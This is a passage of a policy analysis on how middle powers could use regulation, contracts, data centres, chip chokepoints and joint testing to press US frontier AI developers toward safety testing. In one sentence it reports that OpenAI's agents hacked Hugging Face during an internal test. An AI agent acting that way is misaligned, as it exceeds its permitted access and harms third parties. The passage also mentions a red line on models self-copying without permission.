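But Washington has objected more to foreigners having a say than to restrictions themselves. In September, it objected even to early testing by AISI, which cannot block a release. A Commission order to hold back an American model would probably provoke a much stronger reaction. The Commission says it prefers dialogue and uses its powers when that isn't enough. It hasn't yet issued an order that would be expensive to comply with, so nobody has had to ask Washington for help, and Leicht's prediction remains untested.

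Another objection is that developers can comply with EU rules without changing anything for customers elsewhere. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can offer the same trained model everywhere and vary only the documentation. It can give European customers full documentation and others the minimum, because the expensive part, training the model, is already done. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose risks may eventually require changes to the model itself.

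Iradukunda (2025), whom Schwab and colleagues also summarise, argues that this exception already covers the Code, whose safety measures apply to the model rather than to each product built on it. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so a signatory would follow the Code worldwide.

Both arguments are right about different duties, and it helps to take them separately.

| Duty | Can a developer limit it to the EU? |
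|---|---|
| Documents and incident reports | Yes. The regulator receives them and nobody else has to |
| Filters and account rules | Yes, as X showed with Grok |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Hardly. The result is true of the same model everywhere |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No. A thief needs only one copy |
| Changes to training | No, unless the developer trains a second model |

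Iradukunda's argument is strongest in the last three rows of the table, but many safeguards against misuse belong in the second row. OpenAI's Daybreak programme already varies the limits by user, so the company could in principle give Europeans stricter ones. A developer can also launch in the United States first and in Europe months later. The model would then be in use elsewhere before the EU's conditions applied, and Europe would already be exposed to any danger from hackers in other countries.

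A duty may change very little even if a developer can't limit its compliance to Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities before the Act required it, and much of the Code describes what careful developers already did. The duty is likely to have a larger effect on a company that would otherwise test less, or when competition might otherwise lead a careful company to cut a test short. Outsiders can't easily observe either effect, but the AI Office could learn a good deal by comparing the answers of the 30 or so companies it has questioned.

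If Leicht is right that developers will fight burdensome rules, and Iradukunda is right that some duties apply everywhere once a developer accepts them, the EU's best option is to impose duties that burden the company little but apply to the model itself. A good example is requiring developers to give outside evaluators enough time to test a model. Another two weeks of testing would be a small burden for OpenAI compared with losing the European market, so it would have little reason to ask the White House to intervene. The evaluators' findings would also apply to the same model in the United States.

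## Bargaining with contracts, data centres and chip supplies

A government without a law like the EU's can still bargain for those extra weeks of testing if it controls something that a developer or the United States wants, such as a large public contract, a site with cheap electricity or a component of AI chips. It can offer this in return for a safety concession, or threaten to withhold it.

### When a threat works

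A government's threat works if the other side would lose more by refusing than by conceding, and believes the government will carry it out. Making the threat believable is often the harder part, because carrying it out usually hurts the government's own country too.

Suppose a government asks a developer to give outside evaluators two more weeks with each new model, and threatens to cancel the developer's contracts if it refuses. The delays would cost the developer $100 million a year, and losing the contracts would cost it $400 million a year. (The numbers are illustrative, but $400 million is about 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.) The developer should therefore concede if it thinks the chance that the government will carry out its threat is above 25%.

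To estimate the chance that the government will carry out its threat, the developer will look at what doing so would cost the government. Suppose standing firm is worth $200 million to the government, because the developer might give in later and other companies would take the next threat more seriously. If ministries can switch to a rival model for $50 million, the government has good reason to act. If hospitals and tax offices have built their systems around the model and switching would cost $900 million, it probably won't. The developer's home government can also change the result by retaliating, for instance with tariffs that cost the country $300 million, which is more than standing firm is worth.

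| Situation | Cost to the country of acting | Chance of action, as the developer sees it | Developer's expected loss from refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is easy | $50m | 80% | $320m | Developer concedes |
| Switching is easy, but the host retaliates | $350m | 20% | $80m | Developer refuses |
| Switching is hard | $900m | 10% | $40m | Developer refuses |

The threat is the same in every row. A government can therefore gain bargaining power by making sure it can change suppliers, without spending more on AI. Chatham House recommends that countries require different suppliers' systems to work together, reserve money for an emergency switch and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance. These steps are meant to protect countries from losing access, but they would also make a threat over safety more believable.

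### What a public buyer can ask for

Contracts are a natural place for safety conditions because the buyer and the developer must agree on terms anyway. The Future Society has suggested conditions for African governments that buy military AI. Suppliers would have to provide testing evidence and report incidents and important changes. Buyers would check the system at delivery and after each update, and could suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims proved false.

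Most of this would suit a frontier model too. The buyer could ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests on the exact version it will use, and for new results whenever the developer updates the model. An incident clause would need to cover more than failures in the customer's own service. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a narrower clause would not have covered.

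Buyers can also ask for terms that protect their access, such as a minimum notice period before the developer withdraws a model and help moving to another. But a developer can't promise to disobey its own government. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June, no customer's contract could have kept Fable running.

Ordinary AI contracts contain few safety terms. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Boilerplate, such as clauses on events outside the parties' control, made up 77%. Transparency provisions, including audit rights and duties to report, made up 5.3%, or fewer than one per contract on average. Cybersecurity provisions made up another 3%. When several states buy together, they often reuse the wording of the first contract, so a good safety clause, or its omission, could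 spread quickly.

Together, buyers do have plenty of money. According to Brookings's paper on middle powers, public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, about 13.6% of the bloc's GDP. Just 0.02% of that would be €400 million, a little more than the contracts in the example. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open them to one another's suppliers. A company could borrow against such commitments, as Airbus could against its launch orders.

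Brookings designed this plan to create customers for middle powers' own industries. It wants buyers to set conditions on legal jurisdiction, operational control, interoperability and security, but doesn't propose requiring testing evidence or incident reports. Governments could add both requirements. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so a requirement to show test results would probably be easier to defend than a preference for local companies, because it would apply to every supplier.

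However, most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, and thousands of separate authorities spend it. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would introduce criteria other than price for cloud and AI purchases. Brookings considers the act a small step that would not necessarily change what public bodies buy.

Even a very large customer may fail to change a developer's mind. Anthropic gave up a $200 million Pentagon contract rather than drop two limits on the use of its models. It would object less to a buyer that wanted more safeguards, but the contract would still have to be worth more than the delay or expense they caused. A government could plausibly get a copy of a test report this way, but is much less likely to get a veto over a release.

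### Published agreements with developers

Several governments have signed agreements directly with frontier developers. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI in public services, but it also includes a promise to continue Anthropic's research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is weaker on this point. It says the parties will work together to understand and reduce risks, but only that this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

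Australia signed a similar agreement with Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) says the agreement centres on a commitment to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute. In the text published by the Australian Government (2026), this commitment consists of "technical exchanges and collaborations" to promote a shared understanding of capabilities and risks.

| Agreement | What it contains on safety | What the developer must do before a release | Legal force |
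|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI; work to reduce security risks | Nothing | None |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible information sharing and safety research with AISI | Nothing | None |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute | Nothing | None |

All three include aims related to safety but set no safety conditions, so a developer could withhold a model from testers, or release one that had performed badly, without breaking any of them. In December 2025 Britain signed another agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, in which both parties affirm a commitment to "secure, responsible AI development".

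The British agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI leave future procurement decisions open, and the Australian agreement with Anthropic explicitly rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulation. This makes sense because public buyers are supposed to treat suppliers fairly. But the governments therefore offer nothing in these agreements that they could later withdraw, so a developer loses little by ignoring the parts on safety.

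In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement, despite its memorandum with Britain. The US and UK had also promised, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, partly to improve their understanding of the most advanced models, but the White House still asked developers to make AISI wait.

These agreements may still be useful because they give officials and company staff a reason to meet, and AISI's private arrangements with developers may be more specific. But a government that wants to set a condition has to write down which models the developer will share, how long before release, and what happens if the developer fails to do so.

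### Trading sites and power for access

AI companies need land and electricity, and some countries have more of both than they can use. The UAE is the main example of a country that trades them for access to AI. It hosts part of OpenAI's Stargate programme and, according to Chatham House, secured a place in the American data centre network and access to advanced models in return. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", but acknowledges that it depends on American technology.

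Neither of these gains gives the UAE a say over how OpenAI trains or tests its models. The UAE could ask for one, but its bargaining power depends on how much OpenAI needs the site. The planned 1-gigawatt site, if OpenAI used all of it, would equal about half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. By 2027, when OpenAI expects to have at least ten gigawatts, the site would provide no more than a tenth of the total.

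The best time for a host country to make demands is probably before a data centre is built. Host countries have often raised their demands after mining companies had paid for mines they couldn't move. A data centre can't move either, but the UAE has put in much of the money for its site, so leaving it idle would hurt the country's own investors. The United States can also attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, and without new chips a host's data centre would soon be outdated.

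The UAE government has only limited control over a model running in Abu Dhabi. It can cut the power, refuse permission to expand or pass a law that binds the operator. It can also inspect the building and measure how much electricity the chips use, but it cannot learn what the model can do by any of these means. The developer can encrypt the weights, keep the keys in the United States and move its customers to another site.

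Hosting wouldn't protect the country from an American order either. The June directive applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so it would have covered an Emirati using a model in Abu Dhabi. To keep a model running against the developer's wishes, the country would need a usable copy of the weights and staff who could operate it. A copy would let the government decide who could use the model and with which filters. But the government still couldn't change how the developer trained the next version, and keeping another copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

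A host government gains more influence if the developer trains models in its country. It could then require notice of any large training run as a condition of supplying power, and use electricity records as a rough check on what the developer reports. It could also delay a run, at least until the developer moved it elsewhere.

Australia has shown that a government can attach conditions to data centres. In its agreement with the government, Anthropic promises to align its Australian operations with the published expectations for data centre developers. A briefing released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that officials consulted Anthropic while drafting those expectations, so Anthropic probably gave up little by accepting them. The same approach could work for a modest safety requirement, such as reporting incidents at a data centre.

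### The chip chokepoints

Every frontier developer depends on chips from a supply chain that runs through a few allied countries. ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan are the best-known chokepoints, but there are others. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly enough to avoid delays. Japan supplies materials and production equipment.

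| Supplier | What it could withhold | How soon the effect would come | Why the threat might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | New lithography machines, parts and servicing | Slowly for new machines, sooner for servicing | Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first |
| Taiwan | Finished AI chips | Quickly | Taiwan needs American support against China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Quickly, because every new AI chip needs it | The American company Micron also makes it |
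| Japan | Materials and production equipment | Depends on stocks | Japan relies on American chips and models |

These are powerful positions, but suppliers can't use them precisely. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping machines because OpenAI had skipped a test, it would hurt chipmakers first, and then every company that buys their chips, including developers that had tested their models carefully. Developers would also keep the chips they already had, so the halt could slow the training of later models but would do little to stop one that was about to launch.

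Under US "foreign direct product" rules, the Commerce Department can control some goods made abroad because their makers used American technology. Brookings notes that these goods include some semiconductor equipment. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to extend American restrictions on Dutch and Japanese lithography machines. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* reports that the bill angered allied governments, which prefer to negotiate such controls.

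The rules can stop ASML from selling to Chinese customers, which gives the Netherlands less freedom to choose other buyers. But the Netherlands can still withhold machines from American customers, because the rules can't force ASML to sell to them.

### Pax Silica

The US government has organised many of these suppliers into Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models and to reduce dependence on rival countries. It launched the group in 2025 with a handful of countries, and Japan and South Korea were early members. The EU joined on June 25, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), although France had initially opposed this. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the group had around two dozen members by then, and that 35 countries signed a separate statement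 on AI opportunity at the summit where the EU joined.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* describes trustworthy AI as essential to its signatories' security. The signatories promise to cooperate on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology, and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The declaration does not commit them to test models before release or report incidents, so the suppliers got no safety concession from the United States in that text. A supplier may have asked for one in private or in another negotiation.

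In November 2026, the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea and the UAE, signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they will set up working groups on AI policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. The Netherlands expected to join the following week. The AI policy group would be an obvious place to raise pre-deployment evaluation.

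Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* relays criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. It may also restrict what members do elsewhere. In a draft letter that Reuters reported in August, the State Department wrote that governments could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department had sent it. Brookings identifies the letter's immediate target as a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but points out that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers, and therefore a joint threat by several suppliers.

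### Are chokepoints the strongest asset?

There is a good case that control of a supply chokepoint gives a government more influence than expertise or market access does. AISI lost early access to new models in September despite its expertise, and a developer can leave a national market that becomes too troublesome. Doing without ASML is much harder. A chokepoint also affects the supply of compute for training, which a rule about finished products often doesn't.

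Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that such bottlenecks can become more valuable as AI improves. When intelligence is cheap, progress depends more on what remains scarce, such as chipmaking equipment, industrial data, robots and factories. If the United States is only slightly ahead of China, it has a strong reason to reward allies that can supply these. Leicht still advises countries to negotiate early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. Leicht recommends seeking access to compute and models and a place under the American security umbrella, though a country could add a request about testing.

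The most serious objection is the risk of retaliation. According to Brookings, Washington might respond even to a cautious middle-power project by attaching conditions to advanced chips, tightening cloud contracts or using security relationships to discourage countries from joining. It could also impose tariffs under Section 232, which allows them on national security grounds. An open threat to cut off supplies would presumably provoke more retaliation. Brookings concludes that countries shouldn't use their positions in the supply chain to apply pressure at all, because doing so would cause the confrontation they want to avoid.

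The supplier would also hurt itself, because ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers are among their countries' most important companies and earn their money by selling to the AI industry. A government would have to explain to their workers and shareholders why it was sacrificing sales to get a foreign company to run more tests. This corresponds to the row of the numerical example in which acting costs the country $900 million, though the real cost could be many times higher.

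Nobody can replace ASML within a few years, but a threat to withhold supplies would give the United States a reason to start developing alternatives. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. The Stanford memo's warning that such leverage may work only once is probably right about an open threat, so a country should hesitate to use it over a single model that its developer will replace within months.

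These objections are persuasive against stopping shipments to American customers, but weaker against withholding a favour. The United States wants the Netherlands and Japan to help it keep advanced equipment from China, and their companies lose sales as a result. Either government could offer stricter controls in return for something modest, such as guaranteed early testing by allied safety institutes. If the United States refused, that government could leave its controls as they were. The threat to do so would be easy to believe because it would protect its companies' sales. But carrying out this threat might let China get more equipment and Chinese developers advance faster, so this leverage could also make the race more dangerous.

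Chokepoints in the chip supply chain are harder to replace than contracts or data centres, but they are difficult to use for safety. They are better suited to negotiating a permanent arrangement with the US government than to changing a particular developer's decision. Contracts give a government much less leverage, but a ministry can use one to ask for a specific test result without starting a trade dispute.

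### Guarantees of access

Since June 2026, allied governments have mostly tried to bargain for access to advanced American models. At the G7 summit that month, leaders and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use them. In a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, one diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick later used a letter to exempt "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Anthropic, so the US government could presumably have withdrawn their access the same way.

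The question came up again before NATO's July summit in Ankara. Stanciuc (*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of hacking, and that the dispute was staying "in the corridors".

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper in which Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would fix a weakness in those contracts, because a customer's agreement with Anthropic doesn't bind the US government. They also recommend running frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch", which would work only if the developer handed over a usable model.

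The possibility that the United States might deny other countries its GPS signal was enough to persuade Europe to pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Washington might therefore guarantee allies access to American AI to discourage them from building their own frontier models. But those models would be harder to sustain than Galileo. A navigation satellite is useful for years, whereas a frontier model can fall behind in months, and few allies could afford to keep replacing one.

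A promise between governments also needs some penalty for breaking it. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to write down each side's obligations, the access they will receive and when either side may suspend the deal. If the United States broke such an agreement, its partner could respond by suspending cooperation on export controls, for example.

Guaranteed access could make people less safe. A government that had promised never to withdraw a model from its allies couldn't act quickly if it discovered that the model was helping people make biological weapons. A better agreement would allow an emergency suspension but require the government to give its reasons and set a date for review. It could also let allied safety institutes keep testing the model during the suspension. In June, AISI lost its access to Anthropic's models just when the US government considered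 them most dangerous.

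## Pooling money, testing and demands with other countries

A single ally has little to offer the United States in return for guaranteed access to its models, and even less in return for better testing. Several countries could offer or threaten more if they acted together. They could build a frontier model jointly, share the work of testing foreign models, or make the same demands of developers and their host governments.

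### A shared frontier model

Running a model costs more as more people use it, but training it costs the same whether it serves one country or thirty. Countries that split the training bill can therefore afford a model that none of them could build alone. Abecassis and colleagues base their blueprint for a partnership of "AI bridge powers" on this point. These are countries that have good researchers and some compute but lack the scale to stay at the frontier on their own.

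The partners would link public supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter with its 24,000 AI chips, to the EU's planned "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000. They would gather researchers at a few core sites and try to bring expatriates home with good salaries and a cause to work for. They would split the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, and companies could contribute private data in return for preferential access. The partnership would make technical bets through many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs, so that it wouldn't have to match American spending.

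Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came fairly close to the frontier for less money. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) replies that the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run. They leave out the cost of earlier experiments and of the AI agents that a developer's own researchers use. Only one method has ever produced a frontier model, so Leicht wants the partners to copy it at full scale.

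Days after Anthropic shut down Fable 5, Leicht estimated the cost at about $500 billion over four years and called the figure an informed guess.

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips, in fairly secure data centres | $275–300bn |
| Keeping voters and existing industries on side | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Compute to use until the data centres are ready | $25bn |
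| Buying existing AI companies | $25bn |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13bn |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3bn |

The total comes to $125 billion a year, about 50% more than OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026, which were equivalent to about $84 billion a year. The project would not have to run a product like ChatGPT, but it would have to pay for chips and staff in cash because it has no valuable shares to offer. The yearly sum is about 36 times the budget for South Korea's planned frontier project, but only about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members that Leicht thinks could come together soonest.

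In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht added that the cost would rise by around $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, a project starting now would need about $600 billion. If the EU gave the project all the chips in five gigafactories, with 100,000 chips each, that would supply a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan.

Money wouldn't be enough, because the US government could stop Nvidia from selling the chips and American developers from supplying coding agents. Leicht suggests a "coercion shield", in which the members threaten to retaliate by withholding chipmaking equipment and materials. But Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, and without South Korea the members would lose much of their ability to threaten the supply of memory chips. The members would also have to use their strongest bargaining asset to protect the project, which would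 leave them little to trade for safety concessions from American developers.

Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. A finance ministry would have to borrow heavily for a speculative venture with no clear customers, and Washington would have good reason to offer individual members a better deal. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht by the blogger guywj, proposes that the same countries pool their leverage and bargain for access to American models. That would cost far less, and if the coalition fell apart, it would do so before its members had spent $500 billion. But a coalition formed to get access would still have to decide whether to ask for anything on safety.

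### Who would set the project's safety rules?

Neither plan names anyone with the power to stop a training run or a release. Abecassis and colleagues want responsible development to be one of the partnership's goals, partly because it would attract researchers. They propose oversight by member states and considerable autonomy for the project's leaders. They would let the founding members decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. That choice is one of the most important safety decisions the partnership would make, because nobody can undo an open release.

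Leicht would give each government a "project czar", a senior politician with expert staff, to explain the project to the government and the government to the people running it. The czars should believe that the project can succeed, and should warn their governments when government action is about to obstruct it. Those qualities would make them well suited to getting the project built but poorly suited to deciding when to stop it.

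To deter defection, the plan would have members commit most of their money in advance and lose it if they left. A government that thought the project was taking too many risks could then object only as a member, unless the founding agreement gave it a veto. The EU's AI Act would apply to a model sold in Europe, but the AI Office would be regulating a project that EU member states had paid for and considered vital to their security. An independent safety regulator would be easier to create before the governments had spent the money.

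CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the aircraft maker Airbus are the usual precedents. Governments have shared CERN's large costs for decades. They also took the early risk on Airbus's commercial aircraft and ended up owning part of a successful company, which is why Leicht borrows its ownership model. But CERN publishes its research, whereas the partnership would have to protect its weights and methods from theft. Airbus differs too, because it can sell one aircraft design for decades and independent regulators decide whether its aircraft may carry passengers. Abecassis and colleagues concede that such precedents would need significant changes to keep pace with AI.

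If the project succeeded, its members would control a frontier model, which no middle power does today, but they would have much less influence over models built by others. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to gain influence in international negotiations and to start a "race-to-the-top" by competing for researchers who care about safety. Both are possible, but the project would also be another strong competitor. Leicht thinks it would need about two years to deploy a frontier model, even if things went well.

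Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project that includes the United States. It would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and eventually absorb other frontier projects. Access to advanced chips would give allies a reason to join. The project would also give them a place inside the organisation that trained the most capable models, and there would be one fewer AI race. But Washington would have to share control of a technology in which its companies already lead. In 2026, it was reluctant even to let AISI test their models first.

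### What the testing network has done

Sharing tests is much cheaper, and governments have already started. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tests. The best results in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversations were around 99%, but the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and topics. The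 institutes also used AI models to rate the agents' behaviour. These ratings differed from those of human reviewers in 23% to 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient.

Britain led the work on hacking, in which testers from Britain, Australia and the European AI Office ran two open-source models on public benchmarks and varied settings such as the number of attempts. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the tests may have understated what the models could do. Anyone who runs such tests can use this finding, but the institutes were mainly studying how to test agents, and UK AISI's account mentions no developer that changed a model or delayed a release as a result.

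Since then, the network has focused on common testing methods. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its members published areas of agreement in February 2026, including that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance and report enough detail for others to repeat it. They completed their first best-practice guide around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's institute that evaluators with few resources should first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The network's own exercises would have been more useful for safety if a developer had needed the results to make a decision.

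### Does one member's access help the others?

The record so far gives a small country little reason to hope that joining the network will let it benefit from AISI's access to unreleased American models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and Kenya's researchers worked on the results. Canada translated and analysed material, and the reports don't show it running a model in any exercise either. A member can therefore contribute a great deal without gaining the means to repeat a test alone. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may omit some work and that a country may have chosen its role.

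These exercises did not depend on early access to a frontier model. No public record shows a member passing such access, or confidential results, to the rest of the network. In September, the White House asked developers to make AISI wait, despite shared membership in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) had already said that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

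The other members benefit from what AISI publishes, but it usually comes out too late to affect a release. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network came out two weeks after OpenAI published the model's system card. The most useful details may never come out. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive biological and hacking data and details of jailbreaks. Withholding them is reasonable because criminals could use them, but another institute would need the same details to check whether a developer had fixed its safeguards.

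Members could share more under a confidential agreement if the developers allowed it, and smaller groups may find this easier. In a joint test reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee start work, and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data. The project let the two institutes exchange expertise without waiting for eight other governments.

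Combining the European AI Office's legal right to evaluate models with another institute's skilled testers would be more powerful. The Office could appoint people from Britain's AISI as outside experts if its selection rules allow foreign officials. Developers couldn't simply refuse the Office, and Britain would depend less on American goodwill. But developers might become as wary of AISI as they are of the Office.

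### Red lines at the United Nations

Governments can also pool their demands. During the UN General Assembly's annual meeting in September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or capability that governments agree to prohibit, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission.

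Leicht thinks most powerful decision-makers on AI haven't heard of the call for red lines, and that the UN can't enforce anything against a major power's wishes. Supporters reply that governments will want a text to work from once the public becomes alarmed. Chatham House (2026) gives them some support, arguing that coordination is close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first, and that countries should prepare to act after an AI-driven crisis. Red lines agreed in advance could save weeks after such a crisis, but until then they probably won't change what a developer does.

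Middle powers could start by prohibiting certain AI capabilities in their own laws, as Schwab and colleagues suggest, without waiting for a global agreement on which ones to prohibit. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A ban on using AI to attack a power station applies only when somebody tries it, whereas a limit on capabilities could stop the release of a model that would make the attack easy.

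### A joint threat to make the leaders stop

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a much more forceful treaty, in which middle powers would prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that middle powers can't win the race or stop it on their own. The usual alternative is to side with a superpower and hope that it avoids catastrophe and respects their sovereignty afterwards.

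The treaty would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside it, and imports of AI services from them. It would define forbidden kinds of research and set a penalty for each, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. Members would act together so that a superpower couldn't easily single one out for punishment. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and recognise a right to self-defence. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, and eventually the superpowers might prefer to join.

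No member would have to impose penalties until the signatories represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This protects early members from confronting a superpower alone. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the GDP condition, but they have only about 9% of the world's people. To meet the population condition, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, whose governments may have quite different priorities.

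Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what it would take to stop the leading states, but considers it politically impossible. Leicht calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" in which each member would gain a lot by defecting.

The coalition may collapse even if every member would prefer it to succeed, because each may gain more by leaving. Suppose success would be worth $2 trillion to a member, and its participation raises the chance of success by two percentage points. Staying is then worth $40 billion to it. If the sanctions cost it $30 billion in lost trade and the United States offers it another $20 billion in investment to leave, leaving is worth $50 billion.

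The proposal's first version didn't deal with this kind of pressure on individual members, as its drafters accept. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, and in the example $15 billion would be enough to keep the member in. They also think the coalition needs leaders who are convinced that superintelligence could destroy their states. If success were worth $10 trillion to the member, its participation would be worth $200 billion, and the American offer wouldn't tempt it.

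This reply shows that a coalition could hold, but not how to find twenty or thirty governments that believe the danger is so great. Governments that don't believe this have no reason to accept the penalty clause. A superpower that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage within a few years might also put up with severe sanctions until then. The drafters say that more extreme measures would probably be necessary in that case, which makes the treaty more dangerous the later it starts.

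The research organisation MIRI also argues that an agreement can work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter and detect forbidden projects. But MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Middle powers have important chip factories and equipment makers, but most of the chips and the largest cloud companies are American. MIRI's argument is therefore much stronger for a coalition that includes the United States than for one formed against it.

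Countries could more easily stay united behind a smaller demand than behind an embargo. If the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada all required two more weeks of outside testing before a model went on sale, each would risk far less, and a developer couldn't avoid the rule by leaving one market. A member could still defect by offering an earlier launch, but it would gain little. The members would first need to have laws that they could coordinate. Only five of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have more than one provision in each of the four areas they examined, and most of the provisions are advisory.

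### Moves since June 2026

The shutdown of Fable gave middle powers a strong reason to work together, but they have so far produced mostly proposals and technical guidance. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) said that other middle powers increasingly recognised the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. The only large sum of money is for computing. In November, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

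| Move | What countries would share | Money | Binding commitment on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's frontier project, June | A frontier developer | $500bn proposed, none committed | None |
| Singapore and South Korea's joint test, June | Testers and methods | None announced | None |
| Testing network's guide, July | Methods | None announced | None |
| UK-led coordination, October | Diplomacy | None committed | None |
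| EU gigafactories, November | Compute | About €30bn planned | None beyond existing EU law |

Britain is a natural organiser for shared testing because it has AISI and is coordinating the testing network for 2026. In April, before the Fable order, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had promised to work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada. But Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) also reports her assurance that this wouldn't weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

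That relationship makes Britain a less convincing leader for any demand that Washington opposes. Leicht uses Britain as the example of a country that the United States might tempt away from a coalition by offering data centres and an exemption from export controls. Britain's partners have their own ties to Washington. Brookings points out that middle powers that haven't built their own framework still follow an American one, such as Pax Silica, by default.

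## How to compare the options for a given country

Close ties with Washington help Britain test American models but make it a doubtful leader of a coalition. Other countries have different strengths, so no single ranking of the options suits them all. A government can work out its own ranking in five steps:

1. Choose a developer's decision that it wants to change.
2. List what it has that developers or their host governments want.
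3. Score each means of influence by what it has achieved so far.
4. Check how the ranking changes in different futures.
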